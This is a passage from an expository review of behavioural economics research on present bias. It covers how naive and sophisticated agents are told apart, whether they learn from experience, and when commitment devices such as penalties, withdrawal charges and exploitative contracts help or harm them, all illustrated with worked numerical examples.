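These bounds describe the worst possible tasks, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave the average case open. The sophisticated agent has the better bound, but it does worse than the naive agent in some tasks with costs. In one of their constructions, with numbers filled in and β = 0.5, the first route costs 100 now and then either 1 if the agent pays promptly or 1.95 if it pays late. The second route costs nothing now and 201.9 later. The naive agent expects to pay promptly, so it values the routes at 100.5 and 100.95 and takes the first. It then pays late, for a total of 101.95. The sophisticated agent foresees the late payment, so it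 values the first route at 100.975, takes the second, and pays 201.9.

### Telling the types apart

As the cake example showed, a naive agent and a sophisticated one can behave identically. To tell them apart, an observer needs either a situation in which they act differently or evidence about what the agent expects.

In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) uses an agent's demand for commitment to measure what it expects to choose later. Suppose an agent prefers, in advance, to exercise rather than stay at home. The experimenter offers a choice between leaving the decision open and a lottery that makes the agent exercise with probability κ and stay at home otherwise. The value of κ at which the agent is indifferent is its own estimate of how often it will exercise if the decision is left open. If it is indifferent at 70% but exercises only 40% of the time, it is partially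 naive. If its estimate is below the actual frequency, it is a pessimist.

Le Yaouanq tested this method on memory lapses, which hardly anyone would want to have. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. He classified 56% as naive, 29% as sophisticated and 15% as pessimistic, and most participants were at least partly aware that they would forget. The experiment shows that the method can work for individuals, but it provides little evidence about present bias, which is a different problem from forgetting.

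The method works without the β–δ formula, but it assumes that the agent knows in advance what it will want to have done. Suppose that exercise is worth 10 on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth the agent is ill and exercise would harm it by 10. The agent exercises on half of its healthy days, or 45% of all days, and predicts this correctly. It would still demand a κ of 56% before accepting the lottery, because the lottery might make it exercise while ill, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it is naive.

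Resisting temptation may also be unpleasant in itself. *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Ahn, Iijima and colleagues, 2019) calls an agent sophisticated if it is indifferent between keeping a choice open and committing to what it will actually choose. A diner who correctly predicts that she will order salad may fail this test, because she would rather go to a restaurant that has no cake to resist. *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) therefore considers whether she would value adding salad to a menu that has only cake. A sophisticated diner values the addition exactly when she will order the salad, while a naive diner may value it and then order the cake.

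This test needs data on both the choice of menu and the later choice from it, so it doesn't apply to savers who have no commitment devices to choose from. It also assumes that the later choice isn't random. Ahn and colleagues argue that no definition of naivety can deal satisfactorily with both random choice and costly self-control. In Le Yaouanq's test, a hidden wish for flexibility can make a sophisticated agent look naive, while the effort of resisting temptation can make it look pessimistic but not naive.

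An agent's actions alone can sometimes reveal that its preferences are inconsistent over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with immediate costs and β = 0.5, in which the agent must act on one of three dates. Acting at date 1 costs nothing and brings a later reward of 1, acting at date 2 costs 5 and brings 8, and acting at date 3 costs 1 and brings nothing. A naive agent passes up date 1 because it expects to act at date 2. At date 2 the immediate cost makes it delay again, so it acts at date 3. No agent with consistent preferences would choose date 3 when date 1 was available. In a similar example with immediate rewards, a sophisticated agent reveals its inconsistency by acting early to avoid a later temptation. In both examples, the observer must know the payoffs to draw the inference.

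In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer an agent's payoffs together with its type, naive or sophisticated. Their simulated agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. A naive agent that prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route there, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given the route, the program computes the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and types. In one set of three trips, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the program still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café.

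This method needs no commitment devices, but it makes many assumptions about the agent. Evans and colleagues specify a hyperbolic discount curve, a particular form of random error and a starting probability for every possibility, and their agents are either fully naive or fully sophisticated. The same route can also have more than one explanation, since an agent that takes the long way round might be avoiding doughnuts or heading for a noodle shop that it doesn't know is closed. In one of their experiments, the 120 people who judged the routes favoured explanations based on temptation, but they knew that the agent preferred the café and had accurate information.

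### Whether experience corrects the error

An agent that repeatedly fails to do what it predicted has evidence that its β̂ is too high. Whether it can learn from that evidence depends partly on the form of its mistake. An agent that is certain of a wrong β̂ cannot learn, because it gives the true value a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. An agent that considers several possible values can learn, but O'Donoghue and Rabin expect such learning to be slow and to carry over poorly from one situation to another. Their 1999 paper mentions the familiar experience of knowing that one's projects always take longer than planned but still being too optimistic about the current one.

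*Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) studies an agent that learns as well as possible. Each day the agent can do an activity whose cost varies, and before it knows that day's cost, it decides whether to commit to the activity or leave the choice open. Leaving the choice open lets it skip the activity when the cost is too high, but it may also skip it out of weakness. The agent is unsure how strong its self-control is, and it learns about this only on days when it leaves the choice open.

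An overconfident agent leaves the choice open, sees itself give in and eventually learns that it was overconfident. An agent that becomes too pessimistic commits itself and then gets no evidence that could correct its belief, so it may bind itself forever against a weakness it doesn't have.

Suppose the activity has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with strong self-control does it whenever the cost is below 0.48, and one with weak self-control only when the cost is below 0.12. By Ali's formulas, committing is worth 0.10 a day to either, while an open choice is worth 0.17 to the strong agent and 0.06 to the weak one. Suppose also that the agent initially thinks the two types are equally likely, remembers only whether it did the activity, and considers only the current day's payoff. If it skips the activity on the first two days, it concludes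 that it has a 26% chance of being strong. It commits whenever that chance is below 33%, so it now commits permanently. A strong agent has a 27% chance of ending up in this position. A more patient agent would experiment for longer, but it may still give up too soon unless it is perfectly patient.

Partial commitments, such as a penalty or a minimum level of saving, can prevent this because they leave the agent some choice, so it continues to learn from its own behaviour. Ali gives a condition under which the available partial commitments guarantee that the agent eventually learns the truth, and shows that a standard model of saving with illiquid assets meets it. This gives some support to the usual assumption that savers are sophisticated, but only for savers with long experience. Learning is slower in unfamiliar situations, where the agent must find out both how much it likes an activity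 and how well it resists temptation.

*Self-Control at Work* (2015) provides some evidence of such learning among employees. Workers whose output responded more strongly to payday were more likely to choose dominated contracts, which could never pay more than the ordinary contract and sometimes paid less. This link grew stronger with experience, as we would expect if workers were gradually learning whether they needed a commitment device.

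## When a binding commitment helps

Suppose the agent in the first worked case, with β = 0.5, incurs a penalty if it drops its task. At date 1, doing the task is worth −2 to the agent, and a penalty of 2 makes dropping it worth −2 as well. If the agent does the task when indifferent, 2 is the smallest penalty that works. The agent never incurs the penalty, and it gains 10 − 7 = 3 by its long-run preferences.

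For a task with cost c and benefit b, the smallest effective penalty is c − βb, provided the penalty takes effect at the moment of choice. If it fell due at date 2, the agent would halve it along with the reward, so it would have to be 4.

The sophisticated agent knows it will drop the task without the penalty, so at date 0 it would pay up to 1.5 for the penalty (half of the gain of 3, because the gain comes later). The naive agent expects to do the task anyway, so it would pay nothing. But if an employer or a parent imposed the same penalty, the naive agent would also gain 3.

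So an agent's demand for a device depends on its believed present bias, β̂, while the benefit depends on its true β. The two can differ in either direction, since a pessimist will pay for a device that it doesn't need. An offer that people have to take up for themselves will miss those who most overestimate their future self-control. (A partially naive agent may also buy a penalty that is too small to work, which is one of the ways in which commitment can do harm.)

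### When circumstances may change

In this example the agent knows everything at date 0, so binding has no drawback. Suppose instead that the task will cost 15 with probability q, and 7 otherwise. At a cost of 15 the task isn't worth doing even by the agent's long-run preferences, since 10 − 15 = −5. A hard commitment forces the agent to do it anyway, so the expected gain from the commitment is 3(1 − q) − 5q. Under the penalty of 2, the agent does the task when it costs 7. When it costs 15, doing it is worth −10 at date 1, so the agent skips it and pays the penalty. The expected gain is then 3(1 − q) − 2q.

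| Chance that the task costs 15 | Gain from forcing the task | Gain from a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 |

Leaving fees aside, forcing the task pays only if q is below 0.375, while the penalty pays if q is below 0.6.

A larger penalty would be worse for the agent. Any penalty from 2 up to 10 leads to the same choices, but the larger the penalty, the more the agent loses each time it pays. With a penalty of 8, it would pay 8 to escape a task with a net loss of only 5, so an outright obligation would be better.

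Uncertainty also gives the naive agent a reason to object to the penalty. Without uncertainty, it never expects to pay, so it has no reason to mind a penalty that is free to adopt. If q is 0.2, it expects to do the task whenever the cost is 7 and to pay the penalty whenever the cost is 15, so it thinks the device's only effect is the expected fine. At date 0 it would pay up to 0.2 to avoid a device that would improve its outcome by 2.

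If an outsider could verify the cost, the contract could waive the penalty when the cost was 15, and binding would always help. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the harder case in which only the agent learns its circumstances. The agent divides its wealth between spending now and saving for later. Just before it spends, it discovers how urgent its present needs are, represented by a weight n on the utility of spending now. It then maximises n × (utility of spending now) + β × (utility of saving). At date 0, it would have liked this choice to use the same n without the β. The designer of the device can remove any combination of spending and saving from the agent's options, but cannot move money from agents with low needs to agents with high ones.

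Suppose first that n is either 1/3 or 5/3, with equal probability, and that utility is logarithmic. By its date-0 preferences, the agent should spend 25% of its wealth when its need is low and 62.5% when it is high. Without a device, and with β = 0.5, it would spend 40% when its need is low and 77% when it is high. The best device allows it to spend only 25% or 62.5%. When its need is low, the agent can't spend the 40% it prefers, and spending 62.5% would leave too little for later even by its biased standards, so it picks 25%. The device achieves the ideal result in both cases.

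This works if β is at least 0.44. With a stronger bias, the agent with a low need would claim the 62.5%, so the device has to allow more spending than is ideal to keep the two cases apart. Once β falls to 0.2, which is the ratio of the two needs, keeping them apart is no longer worthwhile, and the best device fixes spending at 50% in both cases.

When needs vary continuously, the best device always includes a minimum level of saving, provided needs have an upper limit. Suppose n is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. An agent with a need of 1.3 then spends as much as its date-0 self would have wanted for a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. No need is that high, so the date-0 self would never want that much spending, and forbidding it does no harm. The same is true for every need above 1.2, because 1.2/0.8 is 1.5, the highest possible need.

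Amador and colleagues prove that the limit should bind somewhat sooner. In this example, the agent must save at least 44% of its wealth, which constrains it whenever its need is above 1. The most it can then spend is the right amount for a need of 1.25, the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5. If β falls to 0.5, the minimum rises to 50%, and the agent always spends half because it would want to spend that much even at its lowest need.

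A minimum alone is the best device only if higher needs do not become rare too quickly. Formally, if F(n) is the probability that the need is at most n, and f is its density, then F(n) + (1 − β) × n × f(n) must never fall as n rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. At β = 0.5, a need that is 1% higher may be at most about 3% less likely. An even spread of needs meets the condition for every β. Where the condition fails, the designer can do better by also forbidding some middle range of spending, as in the example with two needs. This pushes some agents to spend less and others to spend more, which helps if most of those affected are near the bottom of the range.

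The assumption that needs have a maximum also matters. If needs follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large needs remain fairly likely, the best device either fixes one amount for everybody or imposes no limit, depending on how likely the extremes are.

An agent can set a minimum level of saving for itself by putting part of its wealth into an asset that it can't sell until later. A government can impose a minimum through a pension system. Amador and colleagues note that their reasoning applies equally to a parent or a state that disagrees with the agent, so the agent need not know about its own bias. But whoever sets the minimum must know both the agent's bias, β, and the distribution of its needs, n. These can't be estimated from spending data alone, because the agent's choice depends only on n/β, and a strong need can therefore lead to the same spending as a strong bias.

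The designer may also want penalties. In some versions with three levels of need, the best device makes the agent waste some of its wealth in the middle case, to discourage it from claiming a need it doesn't have. Ambrus and Egorov's *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* uses the same model to show that a charge for early withdrawal can be part of the best contract, although the money is lost from the point of view of date 0. This may help explain why banks and retirement plans charge such penalties even though many savers who pay them have had a genuine emergency.

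### Whether binding is worth its price

Even a sophisticated agent will not bind itself if the gain is smaller than the cost of the arrangement. Laibson's *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015) calculates how large the gain is likely to be. The agent in the model has one task, which takes a single day. The effort required varies from day to day, and the agent learns each morning how much the task would take that day. Each day of delay adds a further loss of L. At date 0 the agent can either bind itself to act on day 1, whatever the effort turns out to be, or leave the decision to its later selves.

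The agent commits only in the region between two others, which Laibson labels "immediate action" and "procrastination". In the first, delay is so harmful that the agent will act on day 1 anyway and has no use for a deadline. In the second, delay does little harm and the effort required varies a lot from day to day, so the agent prefers to stay free because the chance to wait for an easy day outweighs the time it will waste.

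Laibson sets β at 0.7 and the average effort at $20, roughly an hour's wage. If the effort is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, his formulas give these ranges:

| Believed present bias | The agent commits if a day's delay costs |
|---|---|
| β̂ = 0.7 (sophisticated) | $10.77 to $37.14 |
| β̂ = 0.85 (partially naive) | $14.78 to $27.06 |
| β̂ = 1 (naive) | never |

Partial naivety shrinks the range by more than half, cutting from both ends. At $12 a day, the partially naive agent trusts its later selves to use their freedom well, and at $30 it is sure it will act at once. It is wrong in both cases, and a free deadline would help it.

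Laibson's main example is a household that puts off joining a retirement plan and loses $5 a day in employer contributions. This is well below $10.77, so even the sophisticated agent chooses not to commit. It expects a total cost of $15.97, compared with $20 if it had to act on day 1. An agent without present bias would do best by acting on any day when the effort is below $20, and would expect a total cost of $15. Present bias therefore costs the sophisticated agent only 97 cents, and no device could save it more than that.

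With this range of effort, a deadline saves the agent less than $2 however large the losses from delay, so the agent would not pay $5 for one. That $5 is Laibson's crude estimate of the price, including the trouble of setting up the contract. At that price, the agent commits only if the effort hardly varies and delay causes small losses, or if the effort varies by at least $160 either side of its $20 average. The second case is implausible, because on many days the agent would have to enjoy the task enough to pay to do it. The partially naive agent no longer commits in the first case once the price reaches $3.53.

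These small gains come partly from the assumption that an easy day is never far off. In the retirement example, the sophisticated agent acts on any day when the effort is below $14.68. On average it finishes within three days, as does even a fully naive agent. This is hard to reconcile with households that fail to join such plans for years, and Laibson puts the cost of a year's delay at $1,825. If the effort were always close to $20 and delay cost $1 a day, the sophisticated agent would expect to lose about $7.60 by procrastinating, so paying $5 for a deadline would be worthwhile. Laibson presents his numbers as an illustration and grants that other reasonable ones would lead the agent to commit. His calculation shows that present bias alone doesn't imply a demand for commitment, but it doesn't establish that the gains are usually small.

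### Binding an agent that would have resisted

All of these calculations assume that a device helps only by changing what the agent does. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) propose that an agent may benefit from losing an option it would never have chosen. Their example resembles that of the diner who would rather avoid cake than resist it. In the morning, a person prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger if it is on the menu.

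They describe each meal by two numbers, u for how good it is without temptation and v for how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over A of v(y)

The agent chooses the meal x that maximises u + v. Self-control lowers its utility by the difference in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one it chose. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3.

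| Menu | What she eats | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | vegetarian dish | 10 |
| Both | vegetarian dish (10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3) | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Hamburger only | hamburger | 4 |

Removing the hamburger is worth 3 to her, although she wouldn't have eaten it. If its v were 8, she would give in, the full menu would be worth only 4, and removing the hamburger would be worth 6. With two meals, the benefit of binding is the smaller of the effort of resisting and the harm from giving in. As temptation grows without limit, the agent never resists and behaves exactly like Strotz's sophisticated agent, which values binding only if it expects to give in.

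The formula assumes set betweenness, which means that if the agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. This holds if only the most tempting option on a menu causes discomfort. The assumption rules out agents that find ten desserts harder to resist than one, and agents that keep their options open because they don't know what they will want. The account therefore adds a benefit of binding but leaves out its main drawback, the loss of flexibility. Amador and colleagues include both by adding uncertain needs, and find that the best device still always includes a minimum level of saving.

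In this account the agent's preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer later applied the same account to a consumer who can put money into a liquid or an illiquid asset. She spends too much at date 1 if she chooses the liquid asset, because resisting would be too unpleasant. The illiquid asset makes her better off at every date, so it doesn't help one self at the expense of another.

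To find out whether such people exist, an experimenter has to learn whether people want to lose an option and whether they would resist it if they kept it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, did this in a laboratory. Participants did a tedious task for pay and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story by another person in the room. They first ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice of whether to read it, and the story for certain. Toussaert then sometimes gave them the choice even if they had ranked it below no access.

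Between 23% and 36% of the participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked no access to the story first, a free choice second, and the story for certain last, as the lunch example predicts. Only 2.5% ranked no access first and the other two options equal, as a sophisticated agent does if it expects to give in. People who think they *might* give in would also produce the first ranking, so she asked participants to predict what they would do. Nearly all of the people with this ranking expected to resist, and when they faced the choice, only one of them read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants. This is good evidence that some people want to avoid the effort of resisting, but poor evidence of how common present bias is, since a stranger's story is a much weaker temptation than a cigarette.

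If self-control takes effort, hard commitments look better than they did in the example with the uncertain task. Toussaert points out that a tax on a temptation does little for people who already resist it, but a ban on smoking in public places may help former smokers who would not have relapsed without it.

### Naive agents bound by institutions

A fully naive agent never pays for commitment for its own sake, but it may still end up bound. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) starts from the observation that few people buy commitment devices, while many thriving institutions use deadlines, progress reports and compulsory attendance to make their members work. These institutions rarely advertise that they do this. For example, no university attracts students by advertising that it blocks the wifi in its classrooms.

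In Laibson's model, a worker chooses a level of effort, e, which lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2 immediately and raises it by e later. Under the worker's long-run preferences, the best level is e = 1, which gives a payoff of 0.5. When the time comes, the worker multiplies the later reward by β and so chooses e = β. With β = 0.5, the payoff by long-run preferences is 0.375.

What happens to a naive worker depends on how it chooses an employer. If it reads the contract and predicts its own behaviour, a firm can exploit the mistake. The firm offers high pay for very high effort, which the worker expects to deliver, together with much worse terms for the lower effort that the worker will actually choose. The worker may end up with less than it would have had by refusing the job. (This danger may fade in long relationships. Gottlieb and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent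 Agents*, prove that the loss to naive consumers vanishes as the period covered by the contract grows, although some of it remains if firms don't know how present-biased their customers are.)

Real jobs are too complicated for most applicants to predict their behaviour in this way, so they may instead ask how satisfied the present employees are. Laibson calls this "model-free" forecasting, because it requires no theory of one's own future choices. It leads to a different result:

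1. Applicants compare firms by how well the people who work there have done, counting effort and pay equally.
2. Firms compete for applicants, so each has to offer the highest payoff it can, which is the 0.5 from an effort of 1.
3. A worker left to itself would choose an effort of 0.5, so the firm punishes slacking or gives the worker no chance to slack.
4. The naive worker joins because of the firm's record, and doesn't realise that the restrictions produced it.

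In what Laibson calls private paternalism, private institutions advance people's interests by restricting their freedom. Naive workers would see the restrictions as a drawback, so firms have a reason to keep quiet about them.

The arrangement works only if workers cannot easily leave. On a working day, an effort of 1 for a wage of 1 is worth −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 to a worker with β = 0.5. A job requiring an effort of 0.5 for a wage of 0.5 would be worth 0.125, so the worker would switch if they could do so immediately and at no cost. The arrangement also doesn't help with housework and other tasks at home, where usually nobody enforces the effort. It works badly when consequences arrive late, because reports from current employees do not reveal a miner's future lung disease or an inadequate pension. Laibson sees a case for public paternalism in such cases.

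The evidence for private paternalism is mostly indirect. Laibson cites Gregory Clark's argument that workers in the Industrial Revolution "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". But an employer that can't easily observe effort has reason to supervise even workers with no present bias, and a firm needs deadlines to coordinate its staff. So the fact that firms have these rules doesn't show that the rules correct anyone's self-control problem. Better evidence would be that workers under stricter rules are more satisfied afterwards than they had expected, and that the difference is largest among those who most overestimate their future effort.

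## When a binding commitment harms

The smallest penalty that makes the agent complete the task is 2, but the agent has to estimate that figure from its believed present bias, β̂. If it overestimates its self-control, it will choose a smaller penalty, drop the task and incur the penalty too. *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) models this mistake and finds that agents with nearly perfect self-knowledge can lose the most.

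### A penalty that is slightly too small

In the model, an agent knows at date 0 that something harmful, such as gambling, will tempt it at date 1. It can impose a penalty k on itself for giving in. Setting up the penalty is also a burden, p(k), which the agent bears whether or not it gives in, and which rises with k. For example, a gambler can ask nearby casinos to ban her. Then k is the burden of travelling to the nearest casino that still admits her, and p(k) is the trouble of getting onto all their exclusion lists.

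Let k* be the smallest penalty that stops the agent from giving in. Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that its price, p(k*), is less than the harm the agent would avoid, so an effective penalty is worth buying. The agent looks for the cheapest penalty that it expects to work, because a larger one would cost more without changing the behaviour it predicts. But it calculates the threshold from β̂, and if β̂ is even slightly above β, the threshold it gets is below k*.

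Here, giving in means dropping the task. The agent thinks it needs a penalty of 7 − 10β̂, or none if β̂ is 0.7 or more. Suppose the true β is 0.5 and the fee is 10% of the penalty. (Heidhues and Kőszegi have the fee rise faster as k grows, but a constant rate is simpler and gives the same pattern.)

| β̂ | Penalty | Fee | At date 1 the agent | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 0 | 0 | drops the task | 0 |
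| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | drops the task and pays | −1.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.15 | drops the task and pays | −1.65 |
| 0.51 | 1.9 | 0.19 | drops the task and pays | −2.09 |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 2 | 0.2 | does the task | +2.8 |
| 0.4 (pessimistic) | 3 | 0.3 | does the task | +2.7 |

As β̂ falls from 0.7 towards 0.5, the agent understands its present bias better and chooses a larger penalty, but one still too small to work. Its loss therefore grows until β̂ reaches the true value of 0.5, when the payoff jumps by almost 5. Teaching a naive agent most, but not all, of the truth about its present bias would make it worse off.

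The jump occurs because the agent's earlier and later preferences disagree. At date 1, the agent with a penalty of 1.9 is almost indifferent between doing the task and dropping it, so raising the penalty by 0.1 changes its choice. But under its long-run preferences, doing the task is better by 3, and it also saves the agent the 1.9 penalty. An agent with consistent preferences could not gain so much from a tiny change in the penalty, because it would switch only when both actions were about equally good under its long-run preferences too.

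### What the result depends on

In the model, the action is yes-or-no, and the agent can set the penalty to any value and is completely certain of a wrong β̂. Relaxing any of these assumptions can remove the jump.

If the agent can do part of a task, a weak penalty may still help. Suppose the worker in Laibson's model, who chooses an effort of 0.5 when the best effort is 1, can set a penalty for each unit of effort below 1, again for a fee of 10% of the rate. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 sets the rate at 0.4, expecting an effort of 1, and actually makes an effort of 0.9. Its payoff is 0.415, compared with 0.375 without the device, so the penalty is useful even though the forecast is wrong. At β̂ = 0.51 the payoff is 0.446, close to the 0.45 it reaches at β̂ = 0.5, where the forecast is correct.

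Offering only a few penalties also helps. If penalties come in whole numbers, an agent with β̂ = 0.55 wants a penalty of 1.5 but has to choose 2, which is enough to make it do the task. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 still chooses 1 and doesn't do the task. If the smallest penalty on offer is 2, every agent that accepts a penalty does the task. Letting people tailor penalties to their own forecasts may therefore be worse than offering a single strict contract, at least when circumstances are unlikely to change.

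An agent that doubts its own forecast may buy a larger penalty for safety. Suppose it assigns probability q to its β being 0.5 and probability 1 − q to its β being 0.6. A penalty of 1 works only if β is 0.6, so the agent expects a payoff of 3(1 − q) − q − 0.1. A penalty of 2 works in both cases and gives 2.8, so the agent buys the larger penalty if q is above 2.5%.

Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that shifting belief from any higher value to the true β never lowers the agent's welfare, though it may not raise it, since an agent with q at 1% behaves just like one with q at 0. Shifting belief to values close to the true β can still do harm. An agent that thinks β is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.62 buys a penalty of 1.8 to cover the worst case it considers, and ends up with −1.98. If the range is 0.5 to 0.6, it buys a penalty of 2 and ends up with 2.8. The agent must take the true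 β seriously as a possibility, but its average forecast doesn't need to be accurate.

The jump also disappears if penalties make temptation weaker, as they can in Gul and Pesendorfer's account of costly self-control. Heidhues and Kőszegi adapt that account to an agent that underestimates the strength of its temptation. Such an agent buys some penalty even when it expects to resist, because the penalty makes resisting less unpleasant. With a true temptation strength of 1.5 and a price of k², their formulas give these payoffs:

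| Believed strength of temptation | Penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 (correct) | 0.75 | +0.06 |

Becoming slightly less naive still harms the agent at first. But it resists once it believes the strength is 0.4, far below the true value. After that, every further improvement in its self-knowledge helps.

Uncertainty about circumstances changes which agents get hurt. In the study reported in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), 55% of savers defaulted on their savings contracts and incurred penalties they had chosen themselves. John argues that nearly sophisticated agents may avoid commitment altogether. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the task will cost 15, in which case any agent will sensibly skip it and pay the penalty. An agent with β̂ = 0.51 thinks it needs a penalty of 1.9, finds this too expensive given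 how often it would pay, and buys nothing. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 thinks a penalty of 1 is enough, so it buys the penalty, pays it at either task cost and ends up with −1.1. In John's model, the agents most at risk are therefore close to naive, but aware enough to want some commitment.

### Penalties for early withdrawal

The agent does not always set the penalty itself. Andersen, Bhattacharya and Liu (2023), in *Commitment and partial naïveté*, study savers who divide their money between a liquid account and a long-term one that charges for early withdrawal. An earlier version, Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents*, works out three ranges for the charge. For a saver with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.6, they are:

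- **Below 40%.** The saver foresees that it would withdraw early, so it puts more into the liquid account to avoid the charge. It underestimates how much it will want, and still withdraws some of the long-term savings.
- **From 40% to 50%.** The saver expects to leave the long-term savings alone, but withdraws some of them and pays the charge.
- **50% or more.** The saver keeps to its plan, because a dollar later is worth at least as much to it as what it could take out now.

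Raising the charge can harm the saver until the charge reaches the third range. Suppose the saver has $100 in the long-term account, withdraws either everything or nothing, and in its long-run preferences values a dollar equally at both dates. A 10% charge then costs the saver $10, a 45% charge costs it $45, and a 50% charge costs it nothing because it leaves the money in the account. If the saver can withdraw part of the money, a higher charge also reduces the amount it takes out, so raising the charge can help or harm it overall.

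Liu and colleagues prove that with a standard utility function, raising the withdrawal charge always helps a sophisticated saver until the charge is high enough to prevent withdrawals. In their simulations, raising the charge over some range makes sufficiently naive savers worse off, although a charge high enough to prevent all withdrawals is still best for them. The model leaves out emergencies, which are the main reason not to set the charge that high. It implies that the American charge of 10% would deter only savers whose β is at least 0.9.

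### Too much binding

An agent that underestimates its self-control overestimates the penalty it needs. In the first table, this pessimist loses only 0.1 compared with the sophisticated agent, because it pays a slightly higher fee for a penalty that works. If the fee were half the penalty, an agent with β̂ below 0.1 would think it needed a penalty above 6, at a fee of more than 3. It would decide that self-control was not worth the fee and buy nothing.

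The loss can be larger if the agent never needed a device and buys one that removes its freedom. Consider an agent with β = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.6, and a task that costs 15 with 20% probability and 7 otherwise. Without a contract, the agent does the task when it costs 7 and skips it when it costs 15, for an average payoff of 2.4. It wrongly expects to skip the task in both cases, so it signs a contract that forces it to do the task whatever the cost. That reduces its payoff to 1.4 before any fee. Since it thinks the alternative is worth 0, it would pay a fee of up to 1.4 and could end up with nothing. Like the pessimist in Ali's model, it would never discover its mistake.

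An agent that knows its β can still be harmed by a binding commitment if it misjudges its circumstances. Suppose a sophisticated agent with β = 0.5 thinks there is a 10% chance that the task will cost 15, when the chance is really 50%. It expects to gain 2.2 from a contract that forces it to do the task, but its true expected result is a loss of 1. If the contract had instead imposed a penalty of 2 for skipping the task, the agent's expected gain would still have been 0.5 before the fee. John notes that people may also choose unsuitable commitments because they are too optimistic about their income or how well they will keep track of their obligations.

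### Binding that serves the present

Strotz counted debt as a form of precommitment, though it falls outside the strict definition of a commitment device because a loan provides money as well as an obligation. Debt can bind an agent in favour of its present desires, so an agent that borrows may get what it wants now but fare badly by its long-run preferences.

Suppose the agent with logarithmic utility and β = 0.5 receives a third of a cake at each of three dates. Without credit, it eats a third each time, which is the best split by its long-run preferences. If it can borrow freely without interest, it eats 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, as in the earlier cake example. By its long-run preferences, this is as bad as losing 9.1% of the cake and splitting the rest equally.

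A loan with a fixed repayment schedule lets the agent eat 1/2 at date 1 and binds it to 1/4 at each later date. The loss is then 5.5%. The binding part of the contract helps by preventing further borrowing at date 2, but the agent would have done better with no loan at all. An agent that signs while the benefit is immediate has already given in to temptation, so whether a commitment helps depends partly on when the agent makes it.

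### How sellers profit from wrong forecasts

A firm that understands its customers' present bias better than they do can also harm them by designing contracts to profit from their mistakes. Eliaz and Spiegler call a contract exploitative if the customer pays more than their actual choice is worth, judged by the preferences they had when they signed.

As Eliaz and Spiegler recount, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed in 2004 that firms set the price per use below cost for goods like gym visits, where the effort comes before the benefit, and above cost for tempting goods. This pricing gives sophisticated customers a commitment device, but it lets firms exploit naive ones.

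Suppose a gym visit takes an effort of 7 and brings a benefit of 10 later, and that visits cost the gym nothing. A gym without competitors can charge a sophisticated customer with β = 0.5 a membership fee of 5 and refund 2 if the customer visits. The customer goes, and the gym keeps 3. The gym can charge a customer with the same β but β̂ = 0.6 a fee of 4.9, with a refund of 1.9. This customer expects to go and break even, but stays at home and loses 4.9. The refund is slightly too small to get the customer to go, like the penalty of 1.9 in the earlier example, but here the seller chose it for that reason.

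A seller that can't tell how naive each customer is can offer several contracts and let customers sort themselves. In one of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, a casino visitor would at first pay up to $6 for a single game, but after playing it would pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers games at $6 each, or a free first game with the option of ten more for $49.99. The sophisticated visitor takes the first offer because she knows she won't pay $6 for a second game. The naive visitor takes the second for the free game and ends up buying the other ten.

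Between these extremes, Eliaz and Spiegler find a cut-off in naivety. Customers below it get a contract that commits them perfectly, while those above it get exploitative contracts, and the seller's profit rises with naivety. In their credit-card example, the customer plans to spend 0.5 but will be tempted to spend 1. If lending costs 0.6 per unit and customers are spread evenly from sophisticated to naive, the exploitative card charges 0.4 for spending 0.5 and 0.9 for spending 1. It attracts customers who think they are at least 60% likely to keep to their plan. They all spend 1, paying 0.9 for what was worth only 0.75 to them when they signed. Small mistakes do no damage here, because these customers give some probability to being tempted and the seller earns more by not exploiting the least naive.

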